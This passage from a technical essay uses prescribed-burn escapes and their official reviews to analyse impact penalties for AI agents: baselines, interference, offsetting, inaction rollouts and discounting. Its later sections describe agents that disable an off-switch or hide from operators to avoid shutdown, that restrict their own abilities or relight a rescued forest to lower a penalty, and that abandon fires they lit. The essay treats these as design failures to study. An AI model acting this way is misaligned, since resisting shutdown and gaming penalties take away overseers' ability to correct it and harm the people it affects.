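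The size of a planned burn is also a poor guide to the size of its escape. The largest burn on GAO's list covered 6,566 acres in Oklahoma, and only eight acres burned outside it. The Caples burn in California covered 35 acres, and its escape burned 3,158. The burns that planners rated as highly complex didn't have the largest escapes either. All ten escapes above 1,000 acres came from burns rated as moderately complex, while the two from highly complex burns covered 920 acres and eight acres. GAO doesn't give the number of burns at each rating, so the risk at each rating can't be compared.

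Li and colleagues treated escapes above 5,000 acres as outliers when they compared burned area between months and seasons, because one huge fire would hide the usual pattern. They found that escapes were most frequent in May, June, September and November, near the beginning and end of the wildfire season. Removing the outliers makes sense for studying seasons, but an impact penalty calibrated without them would leave out most of the loss.

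### Acres and damage

Even an accurate count of acres would not measure harm very well. GAO found reports of damage in 30 of the 43 escapes (70%). Fire damaged trees or other natural resources in 24 of them, improvements such as fences and roads in seven, and buildings in six. Some escapes caused more than one of these kinds of damage. Nineteen of the fires spread onto land that the Forest Service did not manage.

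A 3,600-acre escape in Wyoming caused no reported damage, while a 14-acre escape in Alabama damaged buildings. A penalty based on the area changed would have been large for the Wyoming fire and very small for the Alabama one. Some escapes even do good. Forest officials told GAO about a pile burn that spread much further than they intended. A few years later, a large wildfire slowed and changed direction when it reached the same area, which helped firefighters protect a nearby community.

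### Why burns escape

GAO sorted the causes of the 43 escapes into five groups: the burn plan, the weather forecast, how the crew carried out the plan, staff and equipment, and pressure to get burning done. Most escapes had several causes. GAO doesn't report how many escapes involved each group, and the reviews it relied on varied in format and content, so its findings don't show which cause matters most.

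Some burn plans named the wrong type of vegetation or gave too little weight to drought, which was present in 18 of the 43 escapes. Others underestimated the difficulty of the burn and so called for too few people. According to the Forest Service's review, planners sometimes ignored the fuel on neighbouring land. Crews also lit test fires in places that did not represent the rest of the site.

Staff often used weather readings and forecasts from somewhere other than the burn site, or misinterpreted them. Wind in mountainous country is hard to predict accurately more than about seven days ahead. That hardly matters for a fire that is out by evening, but when heat remains in the ground for two weeks, nobody can know on the day of ignition what the wind will be in the second week. The Forest Service found that some planners had not considered even the forecast for the days immediately after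 ignition.

Li and colleagues identified wind speed as the main environmental factor in California's escapes. However, they used each place's average annual wind speed, not the wind on the day of the burn, so their result shows that escapes are associated with windy places. This is consistent with the official reviews, many of which attribute the escape to a sudden wind, but it doesn't test that explanation.

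Staffing problems could turn a manageable fire into an escape. In one case on GAO's list, two crews left for other projects while a pile burn was still spreading. In another, backup was due within an hour under the burn plan, but some arrived the next day. The plan also relied on a resource that the Forest Service had no agreement to use.

Pressure affects the decision to light the fire. Suitable weather may last only a few days, and missing it can delay a project until the next season or past the end of its funding. Some staff told GAO they had felt pushed to burn despite doubts about the weather, vegetation or staffing levels. The Forest Service also measures its performance by acres treated, and the agency acknowledges in its own documents that this may encourage burning in risky conditions. This resembles the problem of the brush-clearing agent, except that Forest Service staff care about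 the neighboring forest.

Many of these causes are factual mistakes, such as thinking that the fuel is damp or that help is nearby. An agent that made the same mistakes would calculate too small a penalty, just as a planner who underestimates m expects too small a fire. Raising the scale factor β is a poor remedy because it would also deter the agent from many safe burns.

### Four escapes

None of the four fires in the next table is among GAO's 43. Two happened after 2021, one was a Colorado state burn, and one was a National Park Service burn in 2000.

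| Fire | Ignition | Escape | Time from last ignition to escape | Final size | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermits Peak, New Mexico | April 6, 2022 | April 6, 2022 | 43 minutes | 341,735 acres, merged with Calf Canyon | At least 160 homes and over 900 other structures, for the merged fire |
| Calf Canyon, New Mexico | January 2022, ending January 29 | April 19, 2022 | 80 days | Included above | Included above |
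| Lower North Fork, Colorado | March 22, 2012 | March 26, 2012 | 4 days | About 4,000 acres | Three deaths and more than 20 homes |
| Cerro Grande, New Mexico | Evening of May 4, 2000 | Declared May 5; major run on May 7 | Less than a day to the declaration | About 48,000 acres | More than 200 homes |

#### Hermits Peak

The burn that became the Hermits Peak fire was part of a project to protect a water supply. In 2000 a wildfire put ash and sediment into the water treatment works of Las Vegas, New Mexico. The U.S. Forest Service then planned to thin and burn the forest around Gallinas Creek, which supplies water to about 17,000 people in and around the city. The agency's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) is the official account of what went wrong.

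The crew lit a test fire at 11:34 a.m. on April 6, on top of a knob with little heavy fuel. They thought they could easily put it out there. An hour later the burn boss, the person in charge on site, judged the test successful, and the crew continued. The first small spot fire appeared at 1:35 p.m. Another, at about 2:26 p.m., grew to a quarter of an acre before engine crews surrounded it. At 3:55 p.m. the burn boss reported more spot fires and said the crew had stopped lighting.

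By 4:06 p.m. there were about a dozen spot fires, and the burn boss asked for the backup crews named in the plan. They were at a training event in Taos, which was about 70 miles away according to the 100 Fires Project's *Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon Fire* (2023). At 4:20 p.m. the burn boss ordered everyone to pull back. Ten minutes later the fire ran uphill through the treetops, and at 4:38 p.m. the responsible manager declared it a wildfire.

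Less than two hours earlier, the same crew had contained a quarter-acre spot fire, but the air was getting drier. Relative humidity fell from 30% at 11 a.m. to 18% at 3 p.m. and 10% at 4 p.m. The estimated chance that an ember landing on fuel would start a fire rose from 50% around the time of the test fire to 70% at 3 p.m. In the invented example's terms, the growth factor was rising while the crew stayed the same size, so the containment threshold was falling as the number of fires grew.

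The Forest Service's reviewers found that the crew had followed the approved plan and that the crew believed conditions were within the prescription, but the fuel was much drier than they realized. Snow had fallen the weekend before, and the ignition authorization cited it as a reason not to worry about the long drought. The reviewers also described pressure to catch up after two years of delays, and a short period when a crew was available and the forecast looked suitable. A rule requiring the agent only to follow its plan would not have prevented this fire.

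GAO reports that at least 160 homes were lost, while Wildfire Today, writing in the year of the fire, reported at least 400, along with more than $248 million in firefighting costs and up to 18,000 people evacuated. The fire also damaged the soil across more than half of the burned area, so the ground absorbed less rain. *Wildfire Wednesdays #141*, a newsletter article about the fire, reports that the resulting floods killed at least three people and contaminated Las Vegas's water with ash and debris, the outcome the project was meant to prevent.

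#### Calf Canyon

The Calf Canyon fire started from a pile burn that a crew carried out in patchy snow and finished on January 29, 2022. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Fire Investigators Determine Cause of Calf Canyon Fire* (2022), heat stayed below the surface through three snowstorms, and smoke appeared on April 9. Crews put a control line around the 1.5-acre fire and watched it for the next couple of days.

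Aircraft with heat sensors kept checking the site, and by April 18 they found no heat, according to the 100 Fires Project. The fire came back the next day and crossed the line. By April 21 it covered 220 acres, about 150 times its area on April 9. On April 22, with gusts of up to 67 miles per hour in the region, it merged with the Hermits Peak fire, and the combined fire spread 11 miles to the northwest.

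In a foreword to the Hermits Peak review, Forest Service chief Randy Moore wrote that such an event had been almost unheard of until recently. Cerro Pelado, another pile burn that smouldered undetected, flared up in the same year, which suggests that these events are no longer freak occurrences. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *All Prescribed Fire Projects Declared Out; No Heat Detected*, the national forest responsible for the Calf Canyon burn now orders infrared flights before it declares a season's burns out, using a camera that can detect a heat source the size of a dinner plate. Better cameras should help, but the flights in April 2022 show that a site can look cold from the air one day and burn the next.

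#### Lower North Fork

The Colorado State Forest Service burned about 50 acres southwest of Denver on March 22, 2012, and spent the next two days patrolling the site and putting out remaining heat. Nobody patrolled on March 25, although the burn plan called for it. On March 26 strong winds blew embers out of the burned area and across the control line, starting a fire that killed three people in their homes.

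Six of the escapes on GAO's list were larger than Lower North Fork, which burned about 4,000 acres, but none of the six is known for deaths on this scale. Lower North Fork's four-day delay was much shorter than Calf Canyon's, but long enough for most of the crew to leave and the weather to change considerably.

#### Cerro Grande

The National Park Service lit the Cerro Grande burn in Bandelier National Monument on the evening of May 4, 2000. By early the next afternoon, fire had crossed the line and managers had declared a wildfire. Crews then lit a *burnout*, a common firefighting method that burns the vegetation between a control line and the main fire to remove the fire's fuel. On May 7 the wind rose and drove flames from the burnout beyond the line. Three days later the fire reached Los Alamos.

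Part of the damage therefore came from fire that crews lit to stop the escape. The original burn was still a cause, since without it there would have been no wildfire to fight. But the wildfire's final size also depended on where the crews tried to stop it and on their decision to light more fire with wind approaching.

### Delays and the actions of other people

These histories show why it is hard to choose when to assess a burn. An agent rewarded for clearing the Calf Canyon piles could have received its full reward on January 29. For the next ten weeks, inspectors would have seen burned piles and snow, but not the remaining heat. Even on April 18, after smoke had appeared, they would have seen a small fire that seemed to be out.

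GAO's list doesn't give the time between the last ignition and the escape, so it can't show how common such delays are. Of the 43 escapes, 16 came from pile burns. The Forest Service's review notes that piles now stay alight longer as the climate changes and can rekindle after monitoring has ended. Crews usually burn piles when most seasonal employees are away, so few people may be available to keep watching. The review also found that crews had sometimes dismissed heat because it was still inside the boundary.

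The cause of a fire can become known even later than the damage. The Forest Service acknowledged only in July 2023, after a long investigation, that its own pile burn had caused the 2022 Cerro Pelado fire. An agent that corrected its behaviour only after investigators traced a fire to it could have lit another winter's piles in the meantime.

On April 7, 2022, the day after the Hermits Peak escape, managers declared another New Mexico burn, the South Overflow Wetland burn, a wildfire about two hours after its test fire. Crews stopped its forward spread early the next morning and fully contained it on April 13. It burned about 1,560 acres outside the planned area, less than 1% of the size of the Hermits Peak fire. The response may have contributed to the difference, but the two sites also had different vegetation and terrain, so the comparison doesn't show what a faster response would have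 achieved at Hermits Peak.

An agent therefore has to predict what other people will do in order to predict the effect of lighting a fire. The effect depends on whether a patrol will return on the third day, whether the backup crew is an hour away or at a training event, and whether a manager will declare a wildfire promptly. If the agent assumes a quick and competent response, it will expect little damage from a spark, and its penalty will be small. The planners of the Hermits Peak burn made roughly that assumption when they relied on backup crews who turned out to be in Taos. If the agent assumes no response, it will penalize itself for many fires that a crew would have put out in minutes, as crews did with the first spot fires that afternoon.

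## Which counterfactual the penalty uses

Even an agent that could predict a fire's spread perfectly would need a baseline to compare the result with. If 500 plots burn, the penalty depends on how many are burned in the baseline, which can be the starting state, inaction from the beginning, or inaction for the last step only (stepwise inaction).

To keep the baseline separate from the deviation measure, suppose deviation is the difference in the expected number of burnt plots, and each plot adds β = 0.01 points to the penalty. The landscape is again the dry one, with 1,000 plots and m = 1.5. An unattended fire there burns about 584 plots on average, counting fires that go out by themselves, so the penalty is 5.8 points.

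### The starting state and lightning fires

If lightning ignites a plot in the far corner of the landscape while the agent is clearing its brush, an agent with a starting state baseline can expect to lose 5.8 points for a fire it did not cause. It will therefore leave its work to put the fire out whenever it would lose fewer than 5.8 points by doing so.

This is *interference*, which can do harm even though it may seem helpful here. The penalty would be the same for a mild lightning fire that managers wanted to leave burning, or for a neighbour's prescribed burn, and putting out every fire lets fuel build up. A designer who wants an agent to fight dangerous fires can reward it for doing so, rather than use a starting state baseline, which makes it fight all fires.

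In the standard example, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference as departing from the default course of action for a purpose other than the task. The paper tests for it by setting the task reward to zero. If the agent can then score higher than by following the default, it has an incentive to interfere.

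They apply this test to an agent that receives a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, with no baseline at all. Their simplest example has two states, which could stand for a forest with a lightning fire at its edge and the same forest after it has burned. Doing nothing leads to the burnt forest, and there is no way back. Putting the fire out keeps the forest standing, and the agent can still let it burn later. Let F₀ be the probability that the next task needs a standing forest, and F₁ the probability that it needs burnt ground. Apart from terms common to both choices, letting the forest burn is worth F₁ and saving it is worth F₀ + γF₁. The agent therefore interferes whenever

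F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁

With γ = 0.9, the agent leaves the fire alone only if tasks that need burnt ground are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need a standing forest.

### Inaction and the relit fire

With an inaction baseline, the agent receives no penalty for the lightning fire, because the same plots would have burned without the agent. This works only if the imagined world without the agent contains the same lightning. Suppose lightning starts a large fire in 2% of years, and the designer uses an average over all possible years as the baseline. The average landscape is almost intact, so in a year with such a fire, the agent again has a reason to fight it.

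Krakovna and colleagues discuss this problem with the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the baseline to include the same chance events as the actual world, but they don't know how to arrange this outside a simulator. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) propose that the agent instead compare the probabilities of outcomes given its own actions with their probabilities given the baseline actions. A habit of putting out lightning fires would then count as a deviation in itself. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way.

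The inaction baseline also creates a problem called *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own earlier effects. Suppose the agent earns ten points for putting out the lightning fire. Had it never acted, all 1,000 plots would have burned, so every standing plot now counts as a deviation. If the penalty applies at each step, the agent loses up to ten points per step for as long as the forest survives. Once it has collected its reward, it can stop these losses by lighting the forest again.

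Turner and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that rescues a vase from disposal, collects the reward and then throws the vase away. Whether an agent does this depends partly on the deviation measure. If the measure counts only lost options and ignores delay, a standing forest adds no penalty, because the agent could still burn it, so there is nothing to offset. If the measure gives later options less weight, the time needed to burn the forest counts as a small loss, and the agent has an incentive to offset it.

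Offsetting also carries a risk that grows with time. *Low impact agency* describes short-term offsetting as often desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should also close it. But reversing a change from long ago can do serious harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, if an agent cleared brush from a plot ten years ago and a family has since built a house there, the agent should not put the brush back.

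### Stepwise inaction after ignition

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove both incentives and to allow for the way people and natural processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. The baseline includes the lightning fire, because it was burning before the agent's last action, and the rescued forest, once the rescue is a step in the past. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, partly because it never penalizes an agent for doing nothing.

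That guarantee is a problem when a fire can spread. One step after the agent lights its plot, the stepwise baseline already includes the fire. If the agent then walks away, its behavior matches the baseline, so its penalty is zero even though the forest is burning.

Designers usually deal with delayed effects by adding an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing further. This makes the agent pay for the fire when it lights it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a rollout still leaves a gap. Applied to a burn, their argument runs as follows:

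1. The task requires an action that will cause harm later unless the agent does something about it. To clear the brush, the agent has to light a fire that could spread.
2. The penalty for lighting the fire compares two futures, one in which the agent lights it and then does nothing, and one in which the agent doesn't light it. The difference includes all the damage an unattended fire would do.
3. The agent pays this penalty in full at ignition, whatever it does afterwards.
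4. From the next step on, the baseline already contains the fire, so letting it spread costs nothing.
5. Preventing the damage therefore saves the agent no penalty. If prevention takes any time or effort, the agent does better without it.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to go to the shop. It must open the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the penalty, so the agent goes straight to the shop. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a house in which the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

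In another example, an agent must drive a car along a straight road to its destination. Once the car is moving, it keeps going unless the agent brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no penalty, while braking departs from the default and may be penalized.

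### What mop-up earns

Mop-up corresponds to closing the door or braking. Suppose the agent earns ten points for clearing its plot. One step after ignition, when the plot is bare but the fire has not yet spread, the agent can put out the remaining heat, but it loses 0.1 points for the time and water used. The table shows the agent's total score, assuming that the inaction penalty applies once, after the fire is out.

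| Baseline and measure | Light the plot and leave | Light the plot and mop up |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute change | 4.2 | −1.8 |
| Inaction, either measure | 4.2 | 9.9 |

In the first row, the agent loses 5.8 points at ignition whether or not it mops up, and mop-up only adds a deduction for the work itself. Without that deduction, the agent would be indifferent to mopping up. In the second row, the agent is penalized at ignition and again when it puts the fire out. Putting the fire out changes the expected future from 584 burnt plots to one, and a measure of absolute change counts this as an impact of 583 plots, so the agent loses another 5.8 points.

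Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off can preserve its abilities by hiding from them. Compared with shutdown, hiding is a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But rescuing a forest is also a gain, and the formula cannot distinguish the two.

With either stepwise measure, no value of β makes the agent light the fire and then put it out, as a competent crew does. The agent lights the plot and leaves when β is below about 0.017, and doesn't burn at all when β is higher. With the inaction baseline, the agent lights the fire and puts it out for any β between about 0.0002 and 9.9.

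Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a similar rule for insuring AI agents. An agent would be charged before each consequential action. The charge is the risk of loss if the agent acts, minus the risk if it takes a "safe default" that a contract fixes in advance. For sending an email, the default might be saving a draft. When an action lowers the risk, Chen sets the charge to zero, so the agent gets no credit for it. It is also hard to say what the safe default would be for someone next to a fire.

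A designer could give the agent the credit. The agent would lose 5.8 points for lighting its plot and get almost all of them back for mopping up, which matches the real effect of the two actions together. It couldn't gain points by lighting fires and putting them out, because each credit would only cancel an earlier penalty. But it would also gain 5.8 points for putting out a lightning fire, which it was never penalized for, so the credit would bring back the incentive to interfere.

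### Proposed repairs

Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent an incentive to mop up, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer rewards the agent at every step in which the task remains done, rather than once for finishing. The firefighting agent would keep receiving reward while the forest stood, and would have no reason to relight it. They admit that a designer can't list everything an agent should avoid, but they think it's reasonable to expect the designer to say which results the task is meant to achieve.

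Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other side effects. The firefighting agent loses up to ten points per step while the forest stands, so the designer would have to give it a reward of more than ten. For a reward that large, the agent might bulldoze firebreaks through farms or drain a village reservoir. Second, many tasks have no finished state. An agent that manages fuel across a district, for example, earns its reward gradually over years. Third, an agent that is rewarded for as long as it keeps running has a reason to resist shutdown.

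When rewards are rare, the designer can instead restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. The rescued forest then becomes part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to burn it. But any work the agent left unfinished also becomes part of the baseline. If the baseline had restarted when the Calf Canyon crew finished burning its piles, an agent would have had no reason to go back and dig out the remaining heat. A rollout at the moment of the reward would help if it predicted a fire eleven weeks later.

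*Low impact agency* describes a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the result with doing nothing over the same window. The agent can offset effects within the window, and the penalty does not count effects that appear later. A one-week window would have given an agent a reason to keep patrolling at Lower North Fork, where the fire escaped after four days, but not at Calf Canyon.

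Lindner and colleagues suggest using causes to tell good offsetting from bad. If the task is to reach a goal state, the designer draws a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and identifies the effects of reaching the goal. The agent must not undo those effects, but it may undo anything else. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the agent may not put it back. The open door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent may close it.

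For a burn, the answer depends on how the designer describes the goal. If the goal is a bare plot, the flames cause both the bare plot and the embers that drift over the line, so the embers aren't a consequence of the goal and the agent may put them out. If the goal is a *burned* plot, the heat left in the ground and any fire it later starts are consequences of reaching the goal, so the rule would forbid mop-up. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires a causal graph and that they have no version for tasks without a goal state. They regard offsetting as unsolved.

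### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong, who co-wrote the early paper on low impact, has argued that the stepwise baseline also makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up some reward to limit what its future self can do.

In his example, a robot earns a reward for walking to a blue button. The penalty measures changes in attainable utility for a second goal, reaching a red button. If reaching it is worth one point, that point is worth γⁿ from n steps away. The direct route to the blue button begins seven steps from the red one and passes within three steps of it, so the value of the second goal rises from γ⁷ to γ³ and then falls back. With γ = 0.9, the penalties add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷), or about 0.50.

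Now suppose the robot can begin by disabling its ability to move south, towards the red button, for 31 turns. It would then need at least 34 steps to reach the button. This incurs a one-time penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9³⁴, or about 0.45. The rest of the walk adds no penalty, because no step changes how soon the robot could reach the red button. The robot was never going to go south, so disabling that ability served only to lower its penalty.

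Armstrong later traced the problem instead to the attainable utility measure, which depends on the best the agent could do, so the agent can change it by restricting itself. The starting state and inaction baselines have the same weakness when used with such a measure. A plain count of burnt plots avoids this weakness because the count doesn't depend on the agent's abilities.

On a burn, an impact penalty might lead an agent to give up a useful ability. An agent with a full water tank becomes more or less able to save particular plots as it moves around, and it may be penalized for each change. If emptying the tank incurred a smaller penalty than all those small penalties combined, the agent would do better to empty it first.

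### Landscapes that burn anyway

The inaction and stepwise baselines both use doing nothing as the reference, and Lindner and colleagues object, as Amodei and colleagues did, that doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues described one consequence in their 2018 paper. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car is not penalised, because the crash would have ruined the seats anyway. Similarly, an agent halfway through a burn could drive a fire engine through a neighbour's fence without penalty if the fence would have burned had the agent done nothing.

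In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe the inaction baseline as what happens by default, and they accept that the default may be bad. The baseline is meant to keep the agent from being penalized for outcomes it did not cause. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it gives poor guidance when the agent's task is to reduce an existing danger.

Suppose the agent's plot lies in a narrow gap, so that burning it creates a firebreak. Each year there is a 2% chance of a wildfire, which takes 1,000 plots if nobody has burned the gap and 300 if someone has. The burn itself has a 1% chance of escaping even with a crew present, and 58% of escapes run through the whole landscape. The expected losses in the first year are:

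- Without the burn: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 plots.
- With the burn: 1 plot burned on purpose, 0.01 × 0.58 × 1,000 = 5.8 from escapes, and 0.02 × 300 = 6 from wildfire, or about 13 plots.

Doing nothing is the riskier choice here, even though it involves no action to penalize. The advantage of burning grows if the firebreak lasts, because the agent risks an escape only once. Over five years, the expected loss is about 96 plots without the burn and 36 with it. The 1% escape rate is also pessimistic, at more than six times the Forest Service's figure.

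The impact penalty for this burn depends on how the designer handles chance. If the designer holds the weather fixed, as Krakovna and colleagues would like, each possible year has its own baseline. In the 98% of years without a wildfire, the burn appears as a pure loss. In the remaining 2%, it usually saves about 700 plots. The first column of the next table gives the average deviation in plots under this method. The second column gives the deviation when the designer averages over all years before comparing.

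| Measure | Compare year by year | Average first, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 6.7 | 0 |
| Absolute change | 20.6 | 7.2 |

The burn lowers the expected loss by about seven plots, but three of the four methods penalize it. Comparing year by year penalizes the firebreak in years when it isn't needed, without crediting it for the losses it prevents in other years. The one method that doesn't penalize the burn averages first and counts only losses. It also wouldn't penalize an agent that did great damage in one place, as long as the agent prevented slightly more elsewhere.

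*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses inaction as a reference point without treating it as safe. It calls an agent's performance detrimental if it falls below the value people would get with no agent deployed. The burn is beneficial by that standard, since losing 13 plots is better than losing 20. But the paper measures value by what the designer actually wants, and researchers developed impact penalties because designers find that hard to write down.

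### How often a burn meets a wildfire

Burning comes out ahead with the invented numbers, but the real case is more mixed. The studies led by Kelp and by Higuera-Mendieta found that earlier fire makes later wildfires less severe. But a burn can have this benefit only if a wildfire reaches the treated land before the vegetation grows back.

Beidler, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Encountering Prescribed Fire*, mapped 68,684 prescribed fires on US Forest Service land from 2003 to 2022 and measured how much of the treated area wildfires later reached. Wildfire reached 3.7% of it within five years, 7.7% within ten and 14.4% within fifteen. Many of the encounters in the longer intervals came after much of the burn's benefit had worn off. Beidler and colleagues also note that the evidence for prescribed burning comes mainly from individual fires, and that researchers know less about its effect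 over large areas.

As a rough comparison, 3.7% in five years is about 0.75% a year, well below the 2% in the example. At that rate, burning the gap raises the first-year loss slightly, from about 7.5 plots to 9, but lowers the five-year loss from about 37 plots to 18. The result also depends on how much the burn reduces the size of a wildfire. If the reduction were only 16%, Kelp's figure for severity, the first-year loss at a 2% wildfire risk would be about 24 plots with the burn and 20 without it.

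Regions also differ widely from the national average. In the Northeast and Midwest, wildfire never reached the sites of most prescribed fires, so burns there have to be worthwhile for other reasons, such as habitat. In the Coronado and Mendocino forests in the West, wildfire reached more than 80% of the treated land within fifteen years. An agent in those two forests whose baseline assumes the forest stays as it is would be comparing its burns with an unlikely future.

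## How far ahead the penalty looks

The penalty of 5.8 points for leaving a fire unattended depends on a forecast that runs until the fire is out. One step after ignition, only one plot has burned, so a penalty that compared the actual state with the baseline at that moment would be 0.01 points.

Inaction rollouts extend the comparison into the future. With the stepwise baseline, the procedure is:

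1. The agent acts, for example by lighting a plot. This gives the actual state. The baseline is the state that a no-op would have produced.
2. A model simulates what happens from each of these states if the agent does nothing more.
3. The designer compares the two simulated futures at one or more later steps.
4. The agent pays for the difference immediately, as part of the reward for its action.

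Turner and colleagues show why looking one step ahead is not enough, using an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the deviation measure is the reward the agent could collect if it earned one point per step for staying on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the calculation assumes the agent will choose optimally and disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only one point. If the rollout instead has the agent do nothing after the first step, the agent keeps running if it disabled the switch and shuts down if it didn't, and the difference is the full 250.

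### One later step or all of them

Turner and colleagues compare the two futures only once, at time step 9, after their simulated agent has acted and then done nothing. If the invented fire with m = 1.5 starts at step 0, it has reached 113 of the 1,000 plots by then, so the penalty leaves out almost 90% of what the fire will burn. If step 9 means the ninth step of the whole episode, a fire lit in one plot at step 5 has only four steps to spread and counts as 13 plots. An agent would also have a reason to prefer methods that do their damage after the comparison, such as burning a heap that smoulders.

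Turner and colleagues found that rollout length didn't affect their results, as long as the rollout included the relevant events. But their episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and nothing in them grew.

Krakovna and colleagues object that a comparison at one step misses everything after it. They add up all the later steps instead, giving each less weight than the one before. They apply this to reachability and attainable utility, but it works equally well for a count of burnt plots. If Nₖ is the number of extra plots burnt after k steps of the rollout, the deviation is

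(1 − γ) · (N₀ + γN₁ + γ²N₂ + γ³N₃ + …)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so an effect of constant size counts at exactly that size.

The paper also gives a recursive formula that computes the sum one step at a time, but the formula appears to contain an extra factor of (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that factor gives each step only 9% of the weight of the step before, instead of 90%, and a constant effect of 100 plots counts as 11. The calculations below use the sum.

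The penalty also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose a wildfire is about to take 300 plots at step 5, and the agent stops it by burning 100 of them at step 0. Krakovna and colleagues' formula totals each future before comparing the two. With γ = 0.9, the 100 plots lost early have a weight of 0.41, and the 200 saved from step 5 onwards have a weight of 0.59. The net result is a saving, so a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty. *(In)action rollouts*, a post about this design, describes a stricter version that compares the futures at each step and then adds up the differences. In that version the later saving doesn't cancel the early loss, and the penalty is 41 plots.

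### Discounting against growth

The sum gives step 15 and everything after it a combined weight of γ¹⁵. By step 15 the average fire has burned the whole landscape, so this is also the weight of the final outcome. The next table assumes that the fire follows the average growth curve until no fuel is left. Turner and colleagues' agents used the largest discount factor in the table, 0.996.

| Discount factor γ | γ × m | Weight of step 15 and later | Plots counted in the penalty |
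|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.21 | 281 |
| 0.996 | 1.49 | 0.94 | 952 |

A plot that burns at step j stays burnt in every later step. The weights of those steps add up to γʲ, so the plot counts as γʲ plots. On average mʲ new plots catch fire at step j. With unlimited fuel, the deviation is therefore

1 + γm + (γm)² + (γm)³ + …

If γm is below 1, each generation of the fire adds less to the penalty than the one before, and the total penalty is 1/(1 − γm) plots. With γ = 0.6 and m = 1.5, the total is 10 plots, even for a fire that never stops growing. Enlarging the landscape from a thousand plots to a million raises the penalty only from 8 plots to 9.7.

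If γm is above 1, each generation adds more to the penalty than the one before until the fuel runs out, so most of the penalty comes from later generations. For m = 1.5, this happens when γ is above two thirds. Even then, the penalty can be much smaller than the final loss. With γ = 0.9, it covers only 281 of the 1,000 plots.

The formula also gives slower fires a smaller penalty. With γ = 0.9, a fire with m = 1.05 counts as about 18 plots, compared with 281 for the fire with m = 1.5. Both burn all 1,000 plots, but the slow one takes about 80 steps. A crew has longer to stop it, which might justify a smaller penalty, but in the rollout the agent makes no use of that time.

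When a real fire's area grows with the square of time, discounting eventually outweighs the growth, because the percentage growth per step approaches zero. With hourly steps, the fire's contribution to the sum peaks after about 19 hours for γ = 0.9 and after about three weeks for γ = 0.996. The larger discount factor is enough for most fires that start spreading immediately.

### Holdover fires and the length of a step

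A holdover fire may not start spreading for months, as at Calf Canyon. Ninety days is 2,160 hourly steps, and a discount factor of 0.996 per step shrinks to about 0.0002 over that time. A fire that burned all 1,000 plots after that delay would count as less than a fifth of one plot. If each step were a day, the same discount factor would give the fire a weight of 0.70. A discount factor is therefore a poor measure of an agent's caution unless the designer also states how long a step is.

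A designer using hourly steps would need a discount factor of γ ≈ 0.9997 to give the ninetieth day half the weight of the first hour. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that learning becomes slow and unstable as the discount factor approaches 1. This matters if the agent has to learn a rollout's value from experience. An agent with a good simulator could calculate the value directly, but it would still need to simulate three months of weather.

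Moghimi and colleagues study other ways to discount, including the hyperbolic rule 1/(1 + kt), where t is the number of steps and k sets how steeply the weights fall. With k set to match the first-hour discount of γ = 0.996, damage after 90 days has a weight of about 0.10, roughly 600 times its weight under γ = 0.996. The hyperbolic rule discounts each additional hour less than the last, so damage that grows by any constant factor above 1 per step eventually outgrows the discount.

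The drawback is that preferences can change as time passes. In an example that Moghimi and colleagues borrow, an agent prefers $1 today to $1.10 at the next step, but prefers the $1.10 if both payments are delayed by a year. An agent might likewise plan to patrol a burn next month and then decide against it when the day comes. Their method avoids this by letting the policy depend on the time elapsed since the start. For general discount rules, though, the method needs a known end date, and nobody knows in advance when a holdover fire will be out.

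A single comparison at a very late step would avoid discounting, and by step 15 it would count all 1,000 plots. But it would miss temporary harm, such as a week of smoke, and it would rely on a longer forecast. If m is 1.5 but is estimated as 1.2, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 4 at step 9 and about 11 at step 15.

### Who acts in the simulated future

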